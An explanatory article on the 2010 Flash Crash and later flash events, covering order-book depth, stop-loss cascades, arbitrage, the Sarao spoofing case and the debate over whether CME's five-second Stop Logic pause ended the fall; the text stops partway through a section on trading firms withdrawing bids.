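# What limited the damage in the 2010 Flash Crash and later market flash events

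## How electronic markets match trades and what a flash event is

A flash event is a very large price move, down or up, that mostly reverses within minutes or hours and that no news explains. The best-known case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. Similar episodes have since hit US government bonds, the pound and other markets. These events have done little lasting harm. In *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, a working group of central bankers concluded that such events had generally been short-lived and without immediate consequences for financial stability, but warned that they could erode confidence in markets. Why the harm stayed small is disputed, and the rival explanations all depend on how an electronic market matches buyers with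 sellers.

### The order book

Most electronic exchanges keep an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy (called bids) and offers to sell, ranked by price. Each entry is a limit order, for which the trader sets the worst price they will accept. A market order has no price limit. The exchange's computers match it immediately with the best waiting offer, then with the next best, until the whole quantity has traded.

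The table shows a hypothetical order book with five bids for a share. The middle column shows the book on an ordinary afternoon, and the right-hand column shows it after traders have cancelled most of their orders.

| Bid price | Shares wanted, full book | Shares wanted, thin book |
|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | 1,000 | 100 |
| $49.99 | 2,000 | 200 |
| $49.98 | 3,000 | 200 |
| $49.50 | 1,000 | 500 |
| $45.00 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

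Now suppose someone sends in a market order to sell 3,500 shares. In the full book, 1,000 shares sell at $50.00, 2,000 at $49.99 and the last 500 at $49.98, so the price falls by two cents, or 0.04%. In the thin book, the top four bids take only 1,000 shares in total, and the other 2,500 sell at $45.00. The same order moves the price by 10%, 250 times as far, without any new information about the company, and the seller receives $162,244 instead of $174,970. *Understanding Order Types*, a bulletin for small investors from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives a milder warning that the last traded price is not necessarily the price a market order will get, and that parts of a large order may trade at different prices.

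The quantity waiting at or near the current price is the market's depth. In the full book 6,000 shares sit within two cents of the best bid, and in the thin book 500 do. Depth is one part of liquidity, the ability to trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much. Another is the spread, the gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer to sell, which is the cost of buying and immediately selling again. Trading volume is a less reliable guide to liquidity. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), makes this point, reporting that volume in the main share-index future ran at about ten times its usual level during the crash while depth fell and the spread widened. A market can also trade continuously with little depth. *The U.S. Treasury Market on October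 15, 2014* (2015), a joint report by staff of the SEC, the CFTC, the US Treasury, the New York Fed and the Federal Reserve Board, therefore calls a market "liquid" in the fullest sense only if it is both continuous and deep.

Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018), in *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, tried to separate how much of a sudden fall in the pound came from the selling itself and how much came from a thin order book. From past trading, they estimated that the sell orders they observed should have pushed the price down by 1.03% to 2.87%. The opening drop of 1.8% falls within that range, but the whole fall of nearly 10% is well outside it. They suggested that a loss of liquidity made up the difference, though they found it difficult to say which of several possible causes was responsible for that loss.

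### Who supplies the bids

Many of the bids in a busy book come from market makers, firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference. A market maker that buys at $50.00 and sells at $50.01 makes a cent a share, but it can lose far more if the price drops while it is holding the shares. It especially fears that the people selling to it know something it does not. Noss and colleagues point out that traders may read a burst of one-sided orders as a sign of this. The prudent response for a market maker is to bid lower, or to cancel its bids and find out what is going on. If enough firms do this at once, the full book in the table turns into the thin one.

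Few rules require trading firms to stay in the market. In 2010 nobody had a duty to quote prices in the E-Mini, the main futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, traded in Chicago. On the stock exchanges, firms registered as market makers did have to quote a bid and an offer all day, but the rules generally let them choose the price. A firm that wanted to be out of the market could comply by posting what traders call a stub quote, such as a bid of one cent. In the thin book, a stub quote might be the only bid below the one at $45.

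High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly, now do much of the market making. According to CFTC and SEC staff, a single firm could make more than a million trades a day and would typically aim to end the day holding almost nothing. Estimates at the time often attributed half or more of all US share trading to such firms. They use several strategies, so some may sell into a fall while others bid. Staff of the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC found that firms trading on their own account, many at high speed, had come to supply the vast majority of depth in US government bonds. So in several large markets, most of the displayed depth comes from firms that carry small inventories and can cancel their orders in milliseconds.

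*Liquidity Effects of Trading Frequency* (2015) gives a theoretical argument that speed makes this arrangement fragile. In its model, more frequent trading improves liquidity by giving everyone more chances to trade, as long as traders have no view on which way the price is heading. But once trading is frequent enough, a very slight expectation that the price will move one way can lead them to withdraw, or to post bids far from the share's fundamental value, even when they have plenty of inventory. Liquidity in the model can therefore vanish because of how people trade, without any change in the asset's value. Whether it vanished for that reason on any particular day is an empirical question.

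### Orders and loans that add to the selling

A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Suppose an investor in the example has a stop-loss order for 1,000 shares at $48. In the full book, nothing triggers it. In the thin book, the trade at $45 turns it into a market order, which sells 500 shares to the last buyers at $45 and the rest at whatever lower bids remain, quite possibly stub quotes. The investor gets $45 or much less per share despite setting the stop at $48, and the new low may trigger someone else's stop-loss order. CFTC and SEC staff treated this kind of chain reaction as one hypothesis for why some shares fell much further than the market in 2010. The E-Mini had a partial guard against it. A triggered stop-loss order became a limit order, by default three index points below the trigger, so it could not sell below that limit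 but might not sell at all.

Borrowing can produce forced sales too. In a margin account, the SEC's *Understanding Margin Accounts* explains, a broker lends an investor cash to buy securities and holds the account as collateral. Margin is the money the investor must keep in the account to absorb losses. Suppose an investor buys $10,000 of shares, half of it with borrowed money, and the broker requires the investor's own stake to stay above a quarter of the holding's value. The stake reaches that minimum when the shares have fallen by a third. The broker then makes a margin call, asking for more money, and sells the shares if the investor does not provide it. *Know What Triggers a Margin Call*, from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, adds that the broker does not have to tell the investor about the sale or let the investor choose what to sell.

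Futures traders post margin as well, and they settle gains and losses at least once a day. One E-Mini contract is worth $50 times the index, or $55,000 with the index at 1,100, so a 5% fall costs its holder $2,750. After each session a clearing house, the company that stands between every buyer and seller, sets a closing price for the contract, collects cash from firms whose positions have lost money and pays it to those whose positions have gained. Because these payments are based on the closing price, a plunge that reverses in the early afternoon may barely affect them.

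### How arbitrage ties markets together

An investor who wants to invest in the American stock market can buy hundreds of individual shares, an index future such as the E-Mini, or an exchange-traded fund (ETF), a fund whose shares trade on an exchange and track a basket of assets. All three give the investor nearly the same exposure, so their prices should agree. Traders keep them in agreement through arbitrage, which means buying in one market and selling in a linked one to profit from a price gap.

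Certain large firms can exchange a block of an ETF's shares, typically 50,000, with the fund for the underlying basket of shares. If the ETF trades at $99 while the basket is worth $100 per ETF share, a firm can buy 50,000 ETF shares, swap them for the basket, sell the basket and keep about $50,000 before costs. These trades push the ETF's price up and the prices of the shares in the basket down. If the ETF is more expensive than the basket, the firm does the reverse. When the prices of futures and ETFs diverge, traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other.

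Arbitrage therefore carries a price move from one market to the next whether or not the move made sense. A burst of selling in the E-Mini makes the future cheap, arbitrageurs buy it and sell ETFs or shares against it, and the fall spreads. A recovery spreads in the same way. CME Group (2010), the company that runs the Chicago exchange, maintains that broad moves in share prices generally show up first in the E-Mini because index futures are the most liquid way to trade the whole market. CME has an interest in promoting its own product, but if the claim is right, a small market can lead a very large one. Open E-Mini positions in May 2010 came to about $152 billion, roughly 1% of the value of all US shares. Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes the same tight link between futures and the underlying market in government bonds and currencies.

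### What counts as a flash event

In an ordinary crash, news changes what people think an asset is worth. If the company in the example announced that it had lost its biggest customer, traders would cancel their bids near $50 and post new ones around $45, and the price would stay there. In a flash event, the bids come back near $50. The two can look identical while the price is falling because the order book shows heavy selling and disappearing bids in both, so traders have to decide whether to buy before they know which is happening.

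Published definitions of a flash event describe a sharp, short-lived price move, but they differ on how large it must be and how they treat news. Noss and colleagues define flash events as sharp, short-lived price moves that vastly exceed any perceived change in economic fundamentals. This allows for some news if the move is far out of proportion to it, which is sensible because few trading days have no news. The Liberty Street Economics definition covers extreme moves and reversals within a few minutes. It excludes the jump in the Swiss franc in January 2015 because the Swiss central bank had just announced it was abandoning its exchange-rate floor. *Anatomy of flash events* (Sinclair, 2019) is stricter about size, and requires a move of at least five standard deviations (five times the typical fluctuation), followed by illiquidity or different prices on different trading venues, and then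 a return to near the starting price.

All of these definitions require a recovery, so a fall that never reverses does not count as a flash event. Flash events are therefore brief by definition, and their brevity is not evidence that any safeguard works. The useful comparison is with falls that began in much the same way but did not reverse on their own.

### What limiting the damage can mean

Damage can mean how far the price moves, how long it stays there, or who bears the losses. A safeguard may help with one of these but not the others.

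How far the price moves depends on the size of the orders relative to the depth of the order book. How long it stays there matters mainly because a lasting move can cause more selling. Twenty seconds at $45 hurts the people who sold in that time, and perhaps a few whose stop-loss orders were triggered. If the price is still $45 in the evening, it feeds into settlement payments and margin calls, which create new sellers. Liquidity can take longer to recover than the price does. In the three events that Liberty Street Economics compared, prices turned round within minutes, but depth took up to a week to return to its earlier level.

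When a price fall fully reverses, the loss is largely a transfer from those who sold at the low prices to those who bought. The seller in the thin book received $12,726 less than they would have in the full book. Whoever bought the 2,500 shares at $45 is $12,500 better off once the price returns to $50, and a shareholder who didn't trade has lost nothing. If an exchange later cancels those trades, it changes who bears the loss but doesn't undo the price swing.

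Four explanations recur in the debate over why these events did limited damage. The first is that a trading pause, a temporary stop to trading, halted the fall and gave new orders time to arrive. The second is that traders who had withdrawn checked their systems and the news, decided that prices were too low and came back to buy. The third is that exchanges cancelled the worst trades, which spared the people who had sold at absurd prices. The fourth is that the falls ended too soon to force many borrowers to sell, which would have lowered prices further and forced more sales. It is an open question whether the same limits would hold in future markets that are more tightly linked and where many of the traders are AI trading agents, systems built on learned models that choose and place trades with little or no human approval of each one.

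## What happened on 6 May 2010

American shares were already falling on the morning of Thursday 6 May 2010. Protests over the Greek debt crisis had turned violent in Athens the day before, and the cost of insuring against a Greek default was rising. CFTC and SEC staff described the early trading as a significant but not extraordinary down day. By 2:30 pm Eastern time the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, had lost about 2.5%.

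The bids waiting in the E-Mini order book had also shrunk by more than half before the crash began, from about $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion by early afternoon. These figures come from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the final report that the regulators' staff published on 30 September 2010.

### The fall in the futures

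At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company used a program that fed the order into the market in small pieces. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was filled. The sale took about 20 minutes, compared with about five hours for the company's only other trade of at least this size in the preceding year, which was partly manual.

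An algorithm with a volume target sells faster whenever the whole market trades faster. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) reports E-Mini volume of about 74,000 contracts in the five minutes from 2:30 and about 248,000 in the five minutes from 2:40. A 9% target would be about 6,600 contracts in the first period and about 22,300 in the second. The algorithm would speed up just as much if the extra volume came from trading firms passing the same contracts back and forth as it would if it came from investors who wanted to own them.

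At first, high-frequency traders, longer-term investors and arbitrageurs absorbed the selling. The high-frequency traders together built up about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually hold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, in competition with the mutual fund's algorithm. The E-Mini fell about 3% in those minutes, and arbitrage spread the fall to SPY, an ETF that tracks the S&P 500.

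The price then fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but their combined holding grew by only about 200. They were rapidly buying from and reselling to one another, which the regulators' staff called a "hot potato" effect. By 2:45:28, the E-Mini book had about $58 million of bids left, which was fewer than 1,050 contracts and less than 1% of the morning's depth.

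The E-Mini reached its low of 1,056 at 2:45:28, after falling about 5% in four and a half minutes. At that moment an automatic safeguard on the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, began to climb within half a minute, and by 3:08 were nearly back to their 2:32 level.

### The second crisis, in shares and ETFs

Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had started to recover. The September report therefore describes two liquidity crises, one in the E-Mini and SPY and a second, starting at about 2:45, in individual shares and ETFs. Many firms had paused their trading programs or cut back their bids after the sudden drop, so there were almost no buyers for some shares.

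CME Group traced the share prices of three companies second by second. Shares in the manufacturer 3M reached their low of $67.98 at 2:45:47, 19 seconds after the E-Mini futures reached theirs. Procter & Gamble fell to $39.37 at 2:47:15. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at one cent at 2:47:54, when the E-Mini had been recovering for more than two minutes. Arbitrage had spread the fall from Chicago to the stock market within seconds, but the recovery took much longer to reach these shares.

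Most securities fell roughly in line with the market. Staff of the CFTC and SEC found that for about 86% of securities, the day's low was less than 10% below the 2:40 pm price. The other 14% fell further, some of them to one cent. ETFs did worst. In testimony on 11 May, the SEC reported that more than a quarter of all ETFs had briefly lost over half of their 2 pm price. A few orders instead executed at prices that were far too high, up to $100,000 a share.

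The 14% figure counts a security even if it traded only once at such a low price. Measured by shares traded, the extreme prices were much rarer. According to FOW, about 2 billion shares worth $56 billion changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00, and more than 98% of them traded within 10% of their 2:40 price, which leaves fewer than 40 million shares outside that range. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 level. A sale at a 9% discount was not cancelled, so the seller still had a substantial loss.

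By about 3:00 most of these shares had recovered too. At its worst the Dow was down 1,010 points for the day, or about 9%. It closed down 348 points (MarketWatch, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash*, 2010), or about 3%. Most of that loss came before 2:30, so the crash itself had little effect on the closing level.

### Who was buying and selling

The main study of the trading records is *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. It uses the exchange's confidential record of every regular E-Mini transaction during the day sessions from 3 to 6 May, including which account was on each side. An early version supplied part of the September report's description of the futures market, so the two are not independent sources.

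The study sorts more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. It treats an account as an intermediary if it met three tests over the three days before the crash:

- It traded at least ten contracts on at least one of the days.
- Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of the volume it had traded.
- During the day its position stayed very close to that final level, typically within 0.5% of its volume.

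The 16 most active intermediaries are classed as high-frequency traders, and the rest as market makers. Fundamental buyers and sellers are accounts whose net purchases or sales for a day were at least 15% of the volume they traded. They are probably longer-term institutional investors. Opportunistic traders, who probably include many arbitrageurs, moved in and out of larger positions. Small traders traded fewer than ten contracts a day.

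Slides by Kirilenko and colleagues on an earlier version of the study show how many contracts each class bought and sold on 6 May. The net figures below are purchases minus sales.

| Class of trader | Accounts | Net purchases in the fall, 2:32:00 to 2:45:28 | Net purchases in the recovery, 2:45:33 to 3:08:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 16 | +1,368 | −2,477 |
| Market makers | 179 | +1,205 | −1,566 |
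| Fundamental buyers | 1,263 | +49,665 | +110,369 |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | −83,599 | −110,177 |
| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | +31,446 | +3,909 |
| Small traders | 6,880 | −85 | −58 |

During the fall, fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. High-frequency traders and market makers together took on fewer than 2,600 of these. Opportunistic traders took nearly all the rest, but only at much lower prices.

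Heavy selling continued through the recovery. Fundamental sellers sold about 6,200 contracts a minute on the way down and still sold about 4,900 a minute on the way up. Fundamental buyers increased their purchases from about 3,700 a minute to about 4,900, enough to match the sellers. These figures show who bought, but not why the extra buyers arrived when they did. The labels also depend on each account's position at the end of the day, so an investor who bought heavily after 2:45 counts as a fundamental buyer because of those purchases.

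The study's best-known finding is that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Kirilenko and colleagues related each second's change in the group's holdings to the price change in that second and in the 20 seconds before it, then compared the crash with the three previous days. For high-frequency traders, the relationship during the fall was statistically indistinguishable from normal, while for the slower market makers it changed. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, a small fraction of the 75,000 that the mutual fund wanted to sell.

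The slides conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, which is reasonable if it means that they did not start it. But these traders normally bought as prices rose, sold as prices fell, and got rid of any position quickly, so they could make a fall worse without changing how they traded. The study itself notes that their sale of about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause coincided with significant further falls in the price.

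The data also include only completed trades, so they cannot show which firms cancelled their bids as the book emptied. They cover only E-Mini futures, and high-frequency traders may have acted differently in individual shares.

### The dispute over the trigger

In May 2010 the regulators' staff had found no evidence that a typing error, hacking or terrorism set off the crash. By September they regarded the mutual fund's sale as the main trigger. CME Group objected the day after they published this view. It pointed out that the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume, and that the fund made less than 5% of all sales in the three and a half minutes before the low. It added that more than half of the fund's selling took place while prices were rising.

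CME was defending its own market, but its point about timing agrees with the regulators' figures, which show that the fund sold only about 35,000 contracts before the low. Its argument from volume is weaker, because much of the volume consisted of trading firms passing contracts to one another. The fund looks far more important when compared with net sales. Its 35,000 contracts roughly equalled the whole gap between fundamental sellers' net sales and fundamental buyers' net purchases during the fall. They were also about two-fifths of fundamental sellers' net sales, with other investors responsible for the rest.

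*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) summarises several accounts that consider causes beyond the fund. The data company Nanex argued that delays in the stock market's price feeds played a large role, in combination with the news from Greece and the futures selling. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found that order flow had become increasingly "toxic" before the crash, meaning more likely to come from better-informed traders. The September report accepted that doubts about the data affected how traders behaved, but did not consider delays the primary cause.

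Another suspect emerged in 2015, when US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader from Hounslow in west London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply and demand. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he admitted making at least $12.8 million from a scheme that ran for about five years.

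According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao's program routinely kept four to six very large sell orders in the E-Mini book, at least three or four price steps above the best offer. The program moved the orders with the market, so they were visible but rarely traded. On 6 May it ran for more than four hours and 25 minutes, with orders worth between about $170 million and more than $200 million, which made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the book. In the court order, Sarao admitted that his actions had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders.

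The timing makes it hard to treat Sarao as the sole cause. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall and more than five minutes before the low. He also admitted to successfully manipulating the E-Mini on at least 12 days, and nothing comparable happened on most of them. His orders may still have mattered earlier in the afternoon by discouraging buyers while the order book was thinning. When a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in January 2020, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that the bogus trades "may have contributed" to the sell-off. Fortune (2016) also judged that broader circumstances had played a major role.

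CFTC commissioner Chilton concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit", and later evidence supports this. A very large seller set no price limit and traded into an order book that had been thinning for hours, partly because of fake orders. The fastest traders were willing to hold only a few thousand contracts.

### Why the trigger does not explain the limit

Settling the dispute over what triggered the crash would not explain why the fall ended and the damage stayed small. The E-Mini had been rising for more than five minutes when the mutual fund stopped selling at 2:51, so the end of its selling did not start the recovery. Sarao's orders disappeared at 2:40, but the fall then became steeper.

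An explanation of what limited the damage has to cover two separate recoveries. Futures prices began to recover at a single identifiable second, when the exchange stopped trading. Shares and ETFs began to recover one at a time over the next quarter of an hour, some of them after trading at a cent.

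## The view that the five-second pause stopped the fall

The E-Mini hit its low in the same second that its exchange paused trading, and it rose when trading resumed after five seconds. Four days later, CME Group argued that the pause had worked very well by "mustering liquidity". If that is right, a rule written in advance limited the damage in the futures market, and other exchanges could copy it.

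### How Stop Logic works

CME calls the safeguard Stop Logic. It is meant to interrupt a chain of stop-loss orders in which each sale triggers the next. CME's platform already limited single orders, rejecting any E-Mini order for more than 2,000 contracts and any sell order priced more than 12 index points below the last trade. Those limits catch typing errors, but they would not stop a chain made up entirely of small, sensibly priced orders.

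Kirilenko and colleagues and the staff of the CFTC and SEC describe how the rule worked in the E-Mini in 2010:

1. When a trade would trigger stop-loss orders, the system works out how far those orders would move the price.
2. If the price would stay within six index points, up or down, trading continues. CME calls this band the "no-bust range", because it normally lets trades inside it stand.
3. If the price would leave the band, the exchange stops matching orders for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders.
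4. The market reopens with the same kind of auction that starts each trading day. The auction sets one starting price from all the waiting orders, and normal matching resumes.

Suppose the last trade was at 1,060, so the band reaches down to 1,054. A stop-loss order triggered at 1,060 can sell no lower than 1,057 because of its default three-point limit. But a sale at 1,057 can trigger a second order that sells at 1,054, and that sale can trigger a third that sells at 1,051, which is below the band. Stop Logic halts trading before the three orders, each within its own limit, can together take the price down nine points.

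No other pause applied to the E-Mini that afternoon. The market-wide circuit breaker required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow, and the Dow did not quite fall that far. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading after 2:30 pm, according to the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011), a panel of academics, executives and former officials that the two regulators set up after the crash.

### Why five seconds might be enough

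In the 15 seconds before the pause, roughly 3,700 E-Mini contracts traded per second. At that pace, the bids left in the book would have lasted less than a third of a second.

An order book with few bids left has trouble refilling while trading continues, because sellers fill each new bid almost at once. During the pause, new bids could accumulate. Five seconds is ample time for a program that reacts in milliseconds to check prices elsewhere and send an order. The triggered stop-loss orders had to wait for the auction, where they traded against the new bids instead of using up the last few bids one after another.

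Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, offered a reason why low prices may not attract value buyers without a pause in trading. Value buyers are investors who buy because they think an asset is worth more than its price. A value buyer who sends a market order during a crash does not know what price the order will get.

A fund might think the E-Mini is worth 1,100 when the screen shows 1,060. If it could be sure of paying 1,060, it would expect to gain 40 points, or $2,000 a contract. If it might instead pay anything from 1,030 to 1,090, the average gain may be the same, but the risk is much greater, so a cautious fund buys fewer contracts. If many funds do this, the price has to fall further before buyers match sellers.

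A limit order caps the price the fund pays, but the fund has to choose its limit before it knows how many other people are selling, and its order is most likely to trade when selling turns out to be heavy. Greenwald and Stein concluded that neither type of order lets traders use all the information needed to reach the price at which supply and demand balance. In their models, a large enough burst of volume pushes prices far from that level.

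They call uncertainty about the execution price transactional risk and argue that a well-designed pause can reduce it. The UK Government Office for Science's review *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes* quotes their view that circuit breakers should aim "to stimulate value-buyer responsiveness". The E-Mini's reopening auction fits this aim because it gathers orders before setting a price.

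Greenwald and Stein's argument applies less well to a pause of only five seconds. The American market-wide circuit breakers in force when they wrote stopped trading for one or two hours, which gave a fund manager time to think and place an order. In five seconds, hardly anyone could respond except through a program that was already running. The argument therefore supports Stop Logic only if enough potential buyers in 2010 were automated, or if the pause also reassured slower buyers who arrived over the next few minutes.

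### The evidence of timing

In testimony to the US Senate on behalf of CME, Duffy (2010) reported that the E-Mini reopened at 1,056.75, three-quarters of a point above its low. It then rose 3.8% in three minutes, to 1,097, recovering most of the loss from the crash.

Bids for SPY, the main index ETF, had shrunk to about a quarter of their morning level by the time of the pause. FOW reports that selling pressure in the E-Mini then eased, buying interest grew, and the E-Mini began to recover, followed by SPY. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, adds that the E-Mini's spread quickly returned to normal.

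More selling was also possible when the pause came. Kirilenko and colleagues found that market makers held the contracts they had bought early in the crash until after Stop Logic triggered. These firms had added about 1,200 contracts since 2:32, more than all the bids left in the book. If they had tried to sell them a few seconds earlier, they could have pushed the price down much further.

This sequence persuaded the advisory committee, which wrote that the pause "worked effectively" and led to an immediate rebound. But the committee relied on the regulators' reports and on testimony about the same few minutes, so its praise gives the claim more authority but no new evidence. Pauses also had political appeal, and *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for "deep breath mechanisms" that would give markets time to restore liquidity.

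The committee also doubted that five seconds would be enough after a fall caused by major news. In the stock market, many high-frequency firms had shut down their programs until senior staff could review them. If firms did the same in the futures market, buyers might need much longer to return. Stop Logic could pause trading again with a wider price band, but the committee feared "cascading limits" that only algorithms could respond to. It recommended that regulators and exchanges consider a second, longer pause if the first failed to attract buyers.

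One short pause may not settle a market after news, because the news gives traders a reason to move the price to a new level and a pause does not remove that reason. CME has since added Velocity Logic, which briefly suspends matching when a price moves a set distance within a set time. *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* (Hartle, 2023) describes how it interrupted trading in Nasdaq 100 futures in December 2022, when lower-than-expected inflation figures set off a steep rally. On 9 April 2025, an announcement that the United States would pause tariffs led to several such interruptions in stock-index futures, according to the data company Databento.

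### Why the timing is weaker evidence than it looks

When a falling price triggers a pause, the last price before it is usually the lowest so far, so the rule itself explains much of the coincidence between the low and the pause. It is more informative that the E-Mini did not go lower after 2:45:33.

A pause does not always stop a fall. investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018) describes an evening in December 2018 when stock-index futures dropped as soon as trading opened. CME imposed several ten-second pauses in a row. The first came at the lowest price up to that point, as the 2010 pause had, but prices kept falling afterward.

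A rule that triggers only at extremes will tend to come before rebounds that would have happened anyway. By 2:45:28 the E-Mini had lost about 5% without news that would explain the drop, and almost no buyers were left in the market. This made the contract attractive to anyone willing to buy. FOW reports that fundamental buyers were already purchasing about ten times their usual amount, so the fall was drawing them in before the pause. In October 2014, US Treasury prices reversed without a pause.

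Kyle and Obizhaeva offer an explanation of the overshoot that does not depend on Stop Logic. Their model predicts how far large sales should move prices, after adjusting for how quickly each market trades. The 2010 fall was somewhat larger than predicted, and they suggest that the selling may have been too fast. If sellers arrive faster than buyers can, the price drops below where it would otherwise settle, then rises as the buyers catch up. A five-second pause would help buyers catch up, but so would any other slowdown in selling.

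The mutual fund sold more contracts in the six minutes after the pause than in the 13 minutes before it. This is evidence against the claim that the pause worked by slowing the largest seller. The pause could still have worked by bringing in buyers, since fundamental buyers did buy faster during the recovery.

### Shares that kept falling

The pause did not end the fall in individual shares such as Procter & Gamble and Accenture. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in both soon after futures prices began to recover, but investors could still trade the shares elsewhere, and prices continued to fall. So even if Stop Logic stopped the fall in futures, it did not directly protect an investor whose stop-loss order sold a share for a few cents.

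The damage in shares would plausibly have been worse had the E-Mini kept falling, because arbitrage was spreading the fall from futures to the stock market. When futures prices rose, arbitrageurs had a reason to buy shares again, though the firms that might have done so had often switched off their programs.

Lee, Cheng and Koh suspected in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash"* that the pause did some harm. They argued that five seconds without futures trading would have broken the link between the futures and the shares. They thought that pauses starting at different times in different markets may have made the crash worse, and that prices recovered only when some shares became so cheap that other investors bought them.

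Their study uses simulated markets in which computer agents trade by fixed rules. Such a model can show that badly matched pauses might drain liquidity, but not that these five seconds did. CME Group found that SPY turned upward at about the same time as the E-Mini, which gives little support to the idea that the pause did harm. A more exact comparison could show whether SPY began to rise while the E-Mini was still closed. If it did, buyers had returned before the futures auction gave them a new price.

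### What a single case can show

Newspapers had drawn a similar conclusion from an earlier pause. Moser (1990), in *Circuit breakers*, noted that they declared the circuit breakers a success in July 1990, apparently because the Dow rose 60 points after hitting one. In December 2018, when prices kept falling through repeated pauses, CME said that the pauses had prevented even sharper moves. If a pause gets credit when prices rise afterward, and also when they keep falling because the fall could have been worse, no outcome can count as evidence against it. A fair test would compare many falls that had pauses with similar falls that had none.

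The 2010 case shows that prices can recover rapidly after a five-second pause, even while a very large seller is still active. Stop Logic paused trading because the system had calculated that the next stop-loss orders would push the E-Mini down more than six points, or about 0.6%. Without the pause, the contract would almost certainly have traded below 1,056, at least for a moment.

Nobody knows what would have followed. Buyers might have come in at 1,049 as readily as they did at 1,056, or the lower price might have triggered more stop-loss orders and led more firms to turn off their programs. FIA's report gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously, because the E-Mini's depth remained much lower than before even after the spread had recovered. With the order book still thin as buyers pushed the price up, another burst of selling could have pushed it down just as quickly.

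## The view that traders withdrew, checked and came back

Shares such as Procter & Gamble and Accenture recovered on 6 May 2010 even though no pause stopped trading in them on every exchange. The simplest explanation is that traders who had stopped bidding found out what they could, decided that prices were too low and started buying again. Procter & Gamble closed above $60 that day, so anyone who bought near its low of $39.37 could make about $20 a share within minutes. A gap that wide attracts buyers even if no exchange intervenes, provided they trust the price on the screen and have money to spend.

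### Automatic stops inside trading firms

Many trading firms had built automatic pauses into their programs. When a monitored value passed a preset limit, the program stopped sending orders, and often cancelled those already in the order book, until a person allowed it to restart. Common triggers were a sharp move in the price of a share or an index, and losses or holdings at the firm that grew too large. Programs also stopped when there were signs of bad data. A firm might receive prices both directly from each exchange and from a public feed that combined them, and treat a mismatch as a warning. On 6 May the public feed ran several seconds late for some shares, so a program could find a mismatch even where the direct prices were correct.

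Staff then had to decide whether to restart. According to the regulators' September report, as FOW quotes it, they asked whether the price moves were bad data, how much the firm had gained or lost, how close it was to its risk limits, and whether its systems could handle the volume. They also worried about trade cancellations. Suppose a firm buys 10,000 shares at $15, sells them moments later at $38, and the exchange then cancels only the purchase. The firm has now sold shares it does not own and must buy them back. If it pays $40 a share, its $230,000 profit becomes a $20,000 loss.

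Prices were falling in many kinds of securities at once, and traders at some firms told the regulators they had feared "a cataclysmic event of which they were not yet aware". Such an event was much harder to rule out than a data error, which a firm can check for by comparing feeds, and in the first few minutes nobody could be sure that one hadn't happened.

Firms therefore responded in different ways. FOW reports that some kept bidding but at worse prices, some offered to trade less, and some stopped bidding. The September report also traced 12 high-frequency firms in the stock market and found that six of them cut back after the E-Mini reached its low. Two largely stopped at about 2:47 and stayed out for the rest of the day. The other four cut back for between one and 21 minutes, and the longest of these cutbacks began at 2:57, when many shares had already recovered. So prices could recover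 without every firm returning, as long as enough of them came back or enough other buyers took their place.

### How withdrawal deepened the fall and protected the firms

Each firm's pause was sensible on its own, but the same price move could trigger many of them. When one firm cancelled its bids, the next sale pushed the price down further, which could trip another firm's limit. This resembles a chain of stop-loss orders, except that each step removes a buyer instead of adding a seller.

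Some withdrawals also sent more selling to the exchanges. Certain market makers normally fill small investors' orders themselves instead of passing them to an exchange. During the crash, many of these firms began sending most of these orders to exchanges, so small investors' sales, including triggered stop-loss orders, reached order books that had very few bids left.

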